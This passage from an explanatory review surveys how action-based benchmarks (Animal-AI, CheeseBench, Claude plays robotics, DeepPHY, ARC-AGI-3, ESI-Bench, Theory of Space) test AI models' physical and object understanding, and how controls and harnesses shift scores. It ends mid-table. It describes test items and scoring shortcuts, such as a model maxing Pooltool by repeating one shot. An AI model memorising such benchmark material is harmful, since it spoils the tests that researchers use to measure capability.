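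The arena can also make a test harder for people. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues included two tests based on experiments in which an animal pulls a string to get food. Infants can solve a physical version at about 42 weeks, but the six- to ten-year-olds did badly on the simulated one. The agent has no arms, so a player has to push one end of a large hook-shaped block to drag the ball out of danger, often while facing away from it. The block is also too big to see all at once. Both versions require understanding that moving one object can bring another with it, but the simulated one adds difficulties that could hide this understanding in a child or an agent.

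Rutar and colleagues identify three abilities involved in understanding objects: dividing a scene into objects, predicting how those objects will behave, and recognising what one can do with them. They object to relying on separate tests of each ability, because such tests often give the system what it should have produced itself using another ability.

Animal-AI can avoid this problem or create it, depending on what input the agent receives. An agent that receives images has to pick out the ball and the walls for itself. Researchers can instead give it simulated rays, which give the type and distance of the object in each direction. An agent with rays might pass a hidden-ball test without being able to divide an image into objects.

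When a task tests all the abilities together, a failure could come from any of them. A visible control reduces this problem without splitting up the task, since the agent still has to recognise the ball, plan a route and steer. The control worked well for Dreamer 3 on the grid task, but it can't help when an agent fails the control too, as most of the trained agents did with the cups.

Rutar and colleagues also point out that agents trained by reward in a simulator have plenty of practice at acting but little knowledge of the world outside the simulator. They see more promise in systems that have such knowledge and can also act on it. Their main example is a language model controlling an agent in the same arena.

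## Language models in the Animal-AI arena

Language models have trained on far more information about the physical world than a simulator could provide, but they have had little practice at steering a body around walls. In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro control the Animal-AI agent. They gave the models no extra training, because they wanted to test them as ordinary users would find them.

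### One picture, one script

The model receives instructions, pictures of the arena from the agent's position, and a line of text with the agent's remaining health, which falls over time and rises when the agent collects a ball. It then writes a short script using three commands. Go moves the agent forwards or backwards by a number of steps. Turn rotates it by a number of degrees, which the software rounds down to a multiple of six. Think has no effect in the arena but lets the model describe the scene and plan before it moves.

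A program converts the script into frame-by-frame movements, runs it to the end and sends the model one new picture. The model also has all the earlier pictures and scripts from the same test. This continues until the test ends or the model has used 30 scripts. The arena pauses while the model writes, so the model, unlike a child playing the game, doesn't need quick reactions.

Mecattaf and colleagues chose scripts as a compromise. Asking the model for a command at every frame would have cost too much. Other researchers have let language models call ready-made functions for complicated actions, but then the model may not have to do some of the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure.

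### Results by level

The models took the same 40 tests as the children in the earlier online study, four from each level. Each model took each test three times, for 12 runs per level and 120 in total. Mecattaf and colleagues compared the results with those of 59 children and the ten best entries in the 2019 competition.

| Level | How often the models passed | Compared with the ten best agents | Compared with the middle half of the children |
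|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Food, 2. Preferences | Some of the time | Worse | Worse |
| 3. Obstacles | Rarely | Similar | Worse |
| 4. Avoidance | Rarely | Worse | Overlapping |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Occasionally | Worse | Overlapping |
| 6. Generalisation | Occasionally | Worse | Worse |
| 7. Internal models | Rarely | Worse | Worse |
| 8. Object permanence and memory | Occasionally | Similar | Worse |
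| 9. Number, 10. Causal reasoning | Rarely | Similar | Overlapping |

On level 8, where food moves out of sight, the language models did about as well as the competition agents, but those agents did poorly. In the study with children, Voudouris and colleagues found that none of their 30 competition agents reached the average pass mark for level 8, or for levels 3, 9 and 10, the other levels on which the language models matched the agents. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that two groups can get similar scores despite a real difference in ability when both fail almost everything.

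The occasional passes on level 8 are not clear evidence of object permanence either. The prompt included a warning that some balls might not be visible at first and an instruction to explore. A model could find a hidden ball by exploring, without registering where the ball went.

### Adding a worked example

The children had watched a two-minute video about the game before playing. In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models something similar, a worked example with more than 40 pictures of a practice arena and the commands to get through it. The example introduced ramps, danger zones and pushable boxes, with comments explaining some of the steps.

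They used only the first three levels because the models had done so badly on the later ones that a drop in performance would have been hard to detect.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Slightly worse | Slightly better | No change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No change | Worse | Worse |
| GPT-4o | No change | Better | Better |

Three of the nine results improved, three got worse and three stayed the same, as we would expect if the example made no difference. GPT-4o's improvement on level 3 raised it to the lower end of the children's range, but one more pass in 12 runs adds eight percentage points to a pass rate, so a few lucky runs can look like a large gain.

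The result is evidence against the idea that the models failed mainly because they did not know the rules or recognise the objects. Practice might still help, since a model that reads someone else's commands does not learn how far its own commands move it.

### What twelve runs can show

Suppose a model passes three of its 12 runs on a level, a rate of 25%. The four tests are a small sample of the 30 on that level, so its pass rate on tests of that kind could be quite different. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible pass rates:

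( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of independent runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.25 and n = 12, the range is 9% to 53%.

Even that is too narrow, because the runs are not independent. A model that fails a test once will probably fail it again for the same reason, so the second and third runs add less information than runs on new tests would. If r is the correlation between runs of the same test, the 12 runs are worth about this many independent ones:

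effective n = 12 / (1 + 2r)

The 12 runs count as 12 independent results if repeated runs of the same test are uncorrelated (r = 0), but as only four if a model always gets the same result on the same test (r = 1).

| Correlation between runs of the same test | Effective number of runs | Plausible pass rate after 3 passes in 12 | Plausible pass rate after 0 passes in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9% to 53% | 0% to 24% |
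| 0.5 | 6 | 6% to 64% | 0% to 39% |
| 1 | 4 | 5% to 70% | 0% to 49% |

A model's runs on the same level were probably highly correlated, because Mecattaf and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word each time. They noticed that the responses still varied, however. In the extreme case, a model that failed every run on a level might still be able to pass almost half of all tests of that kind.

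The study therefore can't support fine distinctions, such as whether GPT-4o is better than Claude with hidden objects. It gives much stronger evidence of a gap between models and children. The children did better on every level, and both groups took the same tests, so an unusually hard set would have affected both. But the choice of tests can still affect the size of the gap on a single level. On one level 8 test, for example, ironbar beat the average child.

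### Do the failures show missing knowledge?

Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that language models may lack the physical common sense of humans. They also list several ways their set-up put the models at a disadvantage, some of which could cause a model to fail even if it had the necessary physical knowledge.

The models could not see anything while a script was running. If the agent turned 180 degrees, the model got a picture only at the end and could miss a ball halfway round. In a still scene, it could avoid this by turning in smaller steps. The problem is more serious on level 8, where the model has to notice where a moving ball goes. A ball can roll from plain view to a hiding place during one script, and the pictures before and after do not show which way it went. The models got three pictures at the start of each test, which may have shown part of the movement. But a model that missed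 the movement would have to guess, even if it understood that hidden objects continue to exist, so failing such a test does not show that it lacked this understanding.

The models also steered coarsely. Mecattaf and colleagues describe many cases in which a model almost lined up with a ball and then drove past it. Their prompt probably contributed to this, because in it they instructed the models not to turn by less than 25 degrees, though the arena allows turns of six degrees.

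Suppose a ball one unit wide is 15 units away and 12 degrees to the agent's right. If the agent drives straight ahead, it will miss the ball's centre by about 3.1 units:

15 × sin 12° ≈ 3.1

The agent and the ball are each one unit wide, so the agent's centre has to pass within one unit of the ball's centre for them to touch. A model could turn 42 degrees right and then 30 degrees left to face the ball, or drive closer and turn again, but either approach takes extra scripts.

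A near miss like this isn't evidence that a model lacks physical knowledge. The models passed some tests on the first two levels, so they could sometimes steer to a ball. But the 40 tests don't include matched versions of the level 8 tests with the ball left in view, like the controls that Voudouris and colleagues later used with Dreamer 3. Without such controls, the results can't show how much of the poor performance on level 8 came from hiding the ball and how much from poor steering.

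The limit of 30 scripts left little room for these corrections, and the prompt told the models not to combine Go and Turn in one script. One of the four easiest tests has ten yellow balls to collect among ten red ones. Turning towards each yellow ball and driving through it takes about 20 scripts, which leaves about ten for corrections, so failing this test is weak evidence of poor physical knowledge. The limit is a much less plausible explanation for failure when there is one ball behind one wall, because a model that knew where the ball was could reach it in a few moves.

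The models also couldn't learn from one test to the next, because each test started a new conversation. Putting all 40 into one would have cost too much. The children could repeat the tutorial rounds as often as they liked, and they played the levels in order, so they had already played 28 tests when they reached level 8. This makes the comparison less fair, since some of the children's advantage may come from practice with the controls. It is a weaker objection to conclusions about what the models know, because a model shouldn't need practice to know that a ball still exists behind a wall, though it may need practice to reach the ball.

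Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by reading what the models wrote with the Think command. If a model wrote that the ball was behind the left wall and then hit the wall, it probably failed at steering. But what a model writes does not always match what it does. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) put a language model in an arena with a predator that was not always in view. The model wrote that it was moving cautiously towards the goal, but it often entered the arena recklessly, with no apparent strategy.

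Mecattaf and colleagues propose training models on simple navigation first, so that steering ability no longer dominates the results, or letting the models control the agent frame by frame. They also suggest replacing the broad set of 40 tests with more focused ones, such as the O-PIAAGETS tests of object permanence.

### Newer models and rodent experiments

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are long out of date. Researchers have since tried newer models in other action tests, including as robot controllers. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) cites six evaluations of GPT-6 Astra in that role.

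Some of these tests also draw on developmental psychology. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025) tested models in a simulated home on tasks based on early childhood development, and found that they struggled with the tasks that required understanding objects. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tests whether programs that control robot arms can get to an object placed among clutter, under a cover or inside a drawer. As in Piaget's tests, knowing where the object is isn't enough, because the program has to move the obstacle or reach around it.

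*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine laboratory experiments with rats and mice into tests for language models. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* had earlier found that models performed close to chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. *CheeseBench* included newer models and produced much better results.

CheeseBench presents each maze or chamber as a grid of text characters, without pictures or 3D physics. The model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. It writes up to eight actions at a time and can keep notes of up to 500 characters. The prompt gives the goal of maximising reward but doesn't describe the task, so the model has to work out the task from what happens, as a rat would.

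Some of the nine experiments require memory for things the animal can't see, though none tests object permanence directly. In the radial arm maze, four of eight arms contain food, and the animal has to visit those four without returning to one it has already emptied. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial and Claude Opus 4.6 in 90%, while the best of six openly available models succeeded in 10%. Bugaud's estimate for rodents is 70%.

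Across all nine tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7%, compared with 68.0% for the best open model and 38.0% for random actions. Bugaud describes Opus 4.7 as the first model in the evaluation to match or exceed the estimated rodent average of 78.9%.

The comparison with rodents is rough because no animals took these tests. Bugaud estimated their success rates from published learning curves, converting measures such as swimming distance into passes and failures, and advises readers to treat the estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points. The estimates also describe animals after several training sessions, while the models started with no training on the tasks.

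The scoring also favours the models, because each model saw every task in three text layouts and Bugaud counted only the best result for each task. A model with a 50% chance of passing each trial, given ten trials per layout, would average about 63% in its best layout by luck alone. Using only the standard top-down map lowers the models' overall scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent estimate.

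Some tasks also changed in the conversion to text. In the Morris water maze, a mouse has to learn the position of an underwater platform that it can't see. Bugaud's text grid marks the platform with a symbol, so a simple program succeeds every time by finding the symbol and taking the shortest path. A high score on this task therefore doesn't show that a model can remember a hidden place.

Most of the leading commercial models did surprisingly badly in the shuttle box, where an animal must move to the other compartment after a warning to avoid a shock. They succeeded in only 10 to 40% of trials, though one open model reached 95%. A simple program that learns from rewards reached 100%, but it failed every trial in the spatial mazes. Bugaud suggests that the leading models may be too cautious early on, before they have enough experience of the rewards. If so, their low scores are due more to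 how they explore than to what they can learn.

Bugaud also varied the set-up for one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored 52% when it planned up to four actions at a time and 20% when it planned up to 16, which suggests that acting for longer without feedback can lower scores sharply. That supports Mecattaf and colleagues' concern about models that can't see while they move. Keeping only the latest step of its history, instead of the last ten, raised the score from 27% to 57%.

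Part of this variation is noise. Three runs with what appear to be the same default settings scored 31%, 46% and 47%. Bugaud advises treating the trends as directional and concludes that CheeseBench measures the model and its interface together.

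## How the controls change the score: robots, physics puzzles and simple games

A model that fails an action test may have misunderstood the scene or mishandled the controls. To find out which, researchers can give the same model different controls and see whether its score changes. Berman, Ilie and colleagues did this with twelve language models in *Claude plays robotics* (2026), a study for Anthropic. The models controlled robots in several ways, from setting the force of each motor to instructing software already trained to make a robot walk.

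### Four ways to move a robot

Most of the robots were simulated. They included a pendulum that the model had to balance upright, an arm fixed to its base, a four-legged robot with 12 joints and a humanoid with 29 joints.

| Control interface | What the model does | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | Sets the forces at every step | Claude Opus 4.6 kept the four-legged robot balanced but could not stand it up |
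| Controller code | Writes a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | Several models balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Training a controller | Designs the rewards and the network, then trains it by trial and error | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best walking-robot controllers |
| Ready-made controller | Gives it instructions, such as a speed and direction | Models completed simple navigation tasks |

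Berman and colleagues combined most of the results into one score. Claude Opus 4 scored lowest, at 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview highest, at 0.389. The score averages very different tasks, so a model could raise it by writing better code without understanding objects any better. It also leaves out the navigation tasks that use the ready-made walking controller, which include the ones closest to object permanence.

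The ranking of the models depended on the interface. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball game in which the player uses two flippers to keep a ball in the air. GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly when it worked the flippers itself or wrote code for them, but it was the only model that consistently trained a competent controller.

Much of the newer models' lead on the simple machines also came from practice. Most generations did about equally poorly on their first attempts, but newer models learned more from their failures. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they started with a better grasp of physics.

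For the simple machines and the legged robots, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and a model without extended reasoning needs 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one. Without the pause, every model would have let the robot fall because it responded too slowly, regardless of how well it understood physics. The scores therefore show what the models could do if they were much faster, and overstate what they could do with a real robot today.

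### An arm in a kitchen

The simulator kept running during the arm tests, but this mattered less because an arm on a fixed base doesn't fall over while it waits. The tasks were kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on the stove. The model moved the gripper with short numerical commands and received new pictures and force readings after each movement. It had to work out from the pictures where things were.

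Each model had 200 runs, five on each of 40 tasks. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and the best model, Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 11 runs. Newer models more often reached, touched and grasped the right object before failing.

Berman and colleagues then gave the models a cursor, a small red cross that they could move over the picture from the gripper's camera. The models could also look up which object was under the cross and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The motor commands hadn't changed and the cursor provided no information about how to lift a plate, so many of the earlier failures probably came from misjudging where things were. Coloured maps of distance, which contain similar information, made little difference.

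A bigger improvement came from MolmoAct, a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. It proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every model did far better this way than by moving the arm alone. But MolmoAct did better still without any language model, so its score by itself is the right baseline:

what the model adds = score of model and controller together − score of controller alone

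On the 40 standard tasks, this difference was negative for every model. Mythos Preview lost more than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often replaced good suggestions with its own. The high combined scores mostly reflect MolmoAct's skill, and the language models lowered them.

To see whether a language model could ever help, Berman and colleagues made three new tasks that MolmoAct failed every time. Several language models did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share. The language models must have contributed something to these successes, though MolmoAct may have supplied parts of them, such as the grasp. The results are also imprecise because each model had only 36 runs.

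### Finding, returning and remembering

For the navigation tests, the models sent speeds and directions to the four-legged robot's ready-made controller and received pictures from its front camera. Three of the eleven tasks come close to testing object permanence.

In the search task, a red sphere is hidden behind obstacles in a walled arena 12 metres square, and the robot has to find it efficiently. The robot never sees the sphere being hidden, so it can succeed by checking behind each obstacle in turn, as an agent could in some of the Animal-AI tests.

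In the return task, the robot follows coloured markers along a winding path. All the markers then vanish, and the robot has to get back to the start. It has to remember a place it can no longer see, but it shouldn't expect the markers to persist, because they really have gone. It mainly has to add up its own turns and distances.

The third task is the closest of the three. The model explores an arena with several areas and then answers questions about the layout from memory. To do well, it has to keep track of where things are after they leave the camera's view. The score depends on the answers, so steering matters only because it determines what the model sees.

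Mythos Preview had the highest average over all eleven tasks, 54 out of 100, while Opus 4.6 scored about 38 to 40. Berman and colleagues found that models could complete simple navigation tasks but consistently failed when they had to keep track of space for long. They concluded that the main difficulty was knowing where the robot was.

Their best evidence comes from a compass that added the robot's heading in degrees to each picture. It raised the average score of every model they tried it with. This matters for object permanence because a robot without its correct heading will look for a hidden object in the wrong place, even if the model controlling it retains the object's correct location. But the improvement is an average over all eleven tasks, so it doesn't show how much the compass helped with these three.

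Berman and colleagues also ran a real four-legged robot around an office. In one run, they drew a cross in the centre of the camera image to help Opus 4.6 steer. The model detected a small bin ahead, concluded that it was out of the way because it was to the left of the cross, and walked the robot straight into it. One of the robot's legs caught the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. The model had recognised the bin as an obstacle but misjudged how much room the robot needed.

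All of these models are several releases old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The effects of the cursor, the compass and MolmoAct are more useful because they come from comparing the same model under different conditions.

### Physics puzzles with a few choices

Another approach is to simplify the controls from the start. Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) did this for vision-language models in *DeepPHY*, a collection of six physics games. They labelled the movable parts in most of the games and replaced many fine adjustments with short lists of options. In PHYRE, for example, the model has to make a green ball touch a target by adding another ball to the scene. It picks one of 25 squares and one of five sizes for the ball, which makes 125 possible moves.

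The table compares the best of 17 models with a program that chose at random. Models had up to 10 attempts at each PHYRE and I-PHYRE puzzle and up to 15 at Pooltool.

| Game | What the model chooses | Random choices | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | Where to put a ball and how big it is | 7.6% | 23.1% (OpenAI's o3) |
| I-PHYRE | Which blocks to remove and when | 62.5% | 81.7% (o3) |
| Pooltool | Speed and spin of a billiards shot | 48.0% | 100% (GPT-4o-mini) |
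| Angry Birds | Angle and power of each launch | 17.6% | 41.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Cut the Rope | Which ropes to cut and other parts to use | 11.4% | 26.1% (Claude Opus 4) |

In the sixth game, Kinetix, models switch motors and thrusters on and off. Their success fell sharply as the tasks got harder. People scored 65% on Angry Birds and 41% on Cut the Rope, so those games are hard even for players who understand them.

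Simple controls help both models that understand and models that guess. In I-PHYRE, random choices eventually solved most of the puzzles, so o3's score of 82% is less impressive than it looks. On the first attempt, o3 solved 39% and random choices solved 21%.

GPT-4o-mini's perfect score in Pooltool is even more misleading. Xu and colleagues found that the model kept hitting the ball as hard as possible along the most direct path to a pocket. Because the layout never varied, any shot that worked once would work every time. o3, the best model at PHYRE and I-PHYRE, scored 26% at Pooltool, well below the score for random choices.

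Simplifying the controls can also make a puzzle harder. A random first move in PHYRE succeeds 1.1% of the time, so an average puzzle has only one or two winning moves out of 125. Some puzzles may have none, because the ball would have to go between two squares. If so, even a player with a perfect understanding of physics could not score 100%.

### Describing physics and using it

Xu and colleagues ran each game in two ways. In one, the model only chose an action, and in the other it also had to predict the action's effect. If models understood the physics but acted hastily, predicting first should have helped.

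In PHYRE, most models' scores fell, including o3's, which went from 23.1% to 21.4%. But Claude Opus 4's score rose from 7.2% to 13.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 2.5% to 12.9%, so the effect depended on the model.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding of physics is largely descriptive: they can describe what should happen but cannot bring it about. In their example, a jointed arm in Kinetix has to reach a green object. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that the arm would turn and stretch towards the object, and chose settings for its six motors. On the fifth attempt, after repeated failures, it made much the same prediction and chose exactly the same settings.

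This example doesn't really support the conclusion. Saying that the arm should move towards the object only restates the goal, and a model could do that without knowing any physics. The statement was wrong as a prediction of what those settings would do. The model may also not have known which way each motor turned the arm, which is a fact about the controls. A better test would have the model predict the effects of settings it had not chosen, and compare the accuracy of those predictions with its success at the task.

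In a follow-up, *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on two kinds of physics puzzle and paired it with a second model that predicted the results of possible moves. The pair solved 93.3% of I-PHYRE and 71.0% of Pooltool, which was not in the training. The researchers see the Pooltool result as evidence that the system learns a new game's physics as it plays. But GPT-4o-mini had already scored 100% on Pooltool by repeating one kind of shot, so a high score on it is weak evidence of learned physics.

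### When easy controls are not enough

Some failures remain even when the controls are easy and the model is given the position of every object. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach had language models build structures with a simulated robot arm. The models received the position of every block and had a ready-made command to pick up a block and put it down anywhere. Claude Opus 4.6 could build simple structures this way but failed harder ones.

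One of the hard structures was a T, with two cubes side by side on top of a third. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube is 2 cm from the middle of the lower one, directly above its edge. A cube in that position is about to tip over. The solution is to turn the lower cube by 45 degrees, so that its corners stick out further:

4 / √2 ≈ 2.8 cm

Both upper cubes then have support beneath their centres. Opus 4.6 never tried this in three rounds. It correctly explained in its notes that a cube with only half its width supported would barely balance, but it kept looking for a better order for placing the cubes.

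Opus 4.6 could place blocks and identify why the first one fell, but it still didn't find the solution. Ghugare and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the model kept trying whatever seemed most likely to work immediately and hardly ever experimented. The model may instead have failed to recognize that a turned cube could be a wider support, which would be a gap in its understanding of physics, and the result fits either explanation.

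### Explore first, then take the test

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) separate exploration from testing in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid, each with its own rules. A player can explore for as long as it likes and restart at any time. It has no goal or reward at this stage, but it knows what type of test will follow.

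Each world has three tests. In the first, the player sees a sequence of events with parts covered and has to fill in what is behind the cover at the end. This resembles a test of occlusion, except that the player must infer the hidden part from rules it has only just learned. In the second, the rules change partway through and the player has to report when. In the third, the player has to choose a series of actions to reach a target arrangement.

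This design can help separate what a player knows from how well it acts on that knowledge. A player that fills in covered squares correctly but can't reach the target arrangement has learned something about the world but has trouble using it to plan. A player that fails all three tests may just have explored badly.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading models of the time on AutumnBench, and people did much better. The researchers attribute the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs. Neither is specific to physics, so a low score is not in itself a sign that a model misunderstands objects.

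### A few keys and no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also puts players in unfamiliar worlds, but they have to learn the rules while trying to win. The games use a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so thinking slowly does not put the player at a disadvantage.

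The foundation kept the controls this simple so that the difficulty would come from the logic of each game. The games rely on basic ideas about objects, for example that they persist, collide, block one another from view, fall and bounce. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people completed.

The score for each level compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by a typical person who finished that level:

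level score = min( 1.15, human actions / model actions )²

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that finds the solution only after long trial and error therefore scores almost nothing. Later levels count more than early ones.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores that rose from almost zero to the maximum within a year. The table also includes the best score from the launch for comparison.

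| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

These models can evidently learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, including how its objects behave, in about as few moves as people. The result has less bearing on whether they can follow a real ball behind a sofa, because the models receive each picture as text giving the colour of every cell. The organisation also points out in its article on GPT-6 Astra that the games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

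### The same model with a better memory

Part of the rise came from a change in the harness, the software that passes pictures to the model, sends its actions back to the game and determines what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the original harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from what was left. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

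ARC Prize later compared two harnesses on private games. Its Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
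| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model, the games and the keys were the same in both columns. At the low setting, keeping the model's reasoning raised its score by 80 points. Someone who saw only the 17.5% score might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra couldn't learn how the objects in these games behave. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came with the adapter.

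Other harnesses can give a model more than its own memories. In one of the foundation's experiments, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation infers that the model could read the grid well enough but the harness's strategies did not carry over to every game. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings available to all users but not harnesses made for this test.

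The same distinction helps show how much of a score reflects physical knowledge. Changing the harness or the controls doesn't change what a model learned in training. So if a model fails a task alone but succeeds with help, it didn't fail for lack of physical knowledge, unless the help supplied that knowledge. The Provider Adapter gives back only the model's own reasoning, so low scores without it are weak evidence that the model lacks physical knowledge. The cursor on the robot arm's camera supplies distances, which the model should ideally judge for itself, but not how to grasp or carry anything. MolmoAct supplies most of the skill that the task is meant to test, so we learn much less about the language model when it succeeds with MolmoAct's help.

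## Do action tests measure understanding better than watching and answering?

One reason to let a model watch and answer questions instead is that the controls and the harness can change its score so much in an action test. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close to comparing the two approaches directly. In each, models answer the same questions after exploring a scene themselves and after receiving views they did not choose.

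### Choosing where to look

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *ESI-Bench*, a set of 3,081 tasks in simulated homes, shops and public buildings. They designed the tasks so that the first view isn't enough to answer the question. For example, the model may have to find out what is behind a wall or how many objects are inside a microwave. It can walk, turn, pick things up, put them down and pour out their contents.

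Hong and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 in four ways. They gave each model one picture from the starting position, 30 pictures from a random walk, up to 30 steps to explore, or the pictures from a guided route, which people had checked for mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks.

| Question | Gemini, one picture | Gemini, 30 random pictures | Gemini, exploring | Gemini, guided route | People, exploring |
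|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is behind the wall? | 30.5 | 32.6 | 70.5 | 88.4 | 80.0 |
| Is the object inside the glass? | 44.0 | 45.0 | 52.3 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| How many objects are in the microwave? | 2.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 52.5 | 42.5 |
| What changed while nobody was looking? | 37.2 | 37.8 | 47.3 | 74.5 | 70.8 |
| Will the stack stay up? | 38.2 | 36.0 | 78.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Do the cups form an equilateral triangle? | 27.5 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 44.6 | 74.3 |

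Exploring usually worked better than either one picture or 30 random ones. Gemini averaged 42.5% with one picture and 56.9% when it explored. Random pictures rarely helped and sometimes lowered scores, as when GPT-5 fell from 53.9% to 49.1% on questions about which object was nearer.

However, the comparison with random pictures gives exploring an advantage. A model that explores can lift a sweater to see what is underneath, which a random walk will never show. Hong and colleagues also warn that random pictures can miss the important spot, and that models may struggle to combine 30 images without knowing how the camera moved between them.

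The guided route almost always gave the best results. On a task about fitting objects into containers, GPT-5 got 95.0% right with the guided route. It got 42.5% right when it explored, the same as with random pictures. Hong and colleagues conclude that most failures come from choosing poor actions, not from misreading pictures.

People also did worse without the guided route. When counting objects in closed or covered spaces, they got 77.5% right with the guided route and 42.5% when they explored. These adults surely knew that objects in a closed microwave still exist, so the 35-point drop reflects how well they searched.

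Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, found that models did worse when they explored for themselves than when a simple program explored for them. In the main test, a model has up to 20 steps to look around three connected rooms with four objects in each, then answers questions about the layout from memory, such as which direction one object is from another. In the passive version, the model instead receives a record of the program's observations. Each layout exists both as pictures and as short descriptions, such as "chair is front-left and near".

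| Model | Pictures, exploring | Pictures, program's record | Text, exploring | Text, program's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 57.1% | 72.0% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.5% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.6% | 43.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.3% | 24.9% | 36.8% | 45.6% |

Three people who explored for themselves averaged 96.4% with pictures and 86.7% with text.

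In the picture version, the models did worse despite taking more steps, about 14 to 20 compared with about nine for the program. GPT-5.2 tended to go through each new door as soon as it appeared in view, leaving the previous room partly unexplored. Exploring did help with some questions. When asked which object's viewpoint matched a description, Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.2% after exploring and 57.5% after receiving the record.

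The two benchmarks' results are consistent. In ESI-Bench, a model's own exploration usually gave better results than a random walk but worse than a good route. Theory of Space compares the model's own exploration only with a good route. In both, the score depends on how well the model explores as well as on what it understands.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite research, going back to a 1963 study by Held and Hein, which found that active exploration leads to better spatial understanding than passively receiving the same views. Neither benchmark tests whether this holds for models, because the views differed between conditions. Researchers could test it by recording one model's exploration and replaying it to a fresh copy of the same model.

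Theory of Space also includes a more direct test of what models remember. After each step, the model writes down the coordinates of every object it has seen, including those now out of view. In the picture version, Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked whether each object's recorded position was at least as accurate as one step earlier. This held in only 56% of checks for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Gemini 3 Pro. When given a correct map, both models answered about 95% of the final questions correctly, so their main difficulty was building and keeping the map.

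The researchers then secretly moved or turned some objects and sent the model back to find the changes. According to Stanford AI Lab, GPT-5.2 identified 97.9% of the turned objects in the text version and 14.3% in the picture version. The model was also bad at judging which way an object faced when it first saw it, so the low picture score may reflect a failure to see the change rather than a failure to update its memory.

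### Acting on a predicted video

A video predictor can't act by itself, but an agent can use its predictions to choose what to do. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. Their agent proposes several plans, a video generator predicts what would happen under each, and the agent carries out the plan whose predicted outcome seems best. It then looks again and repeats the process.

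| Task | Agent without generated video | Agent with the most helpful generator |
|---|---|---|
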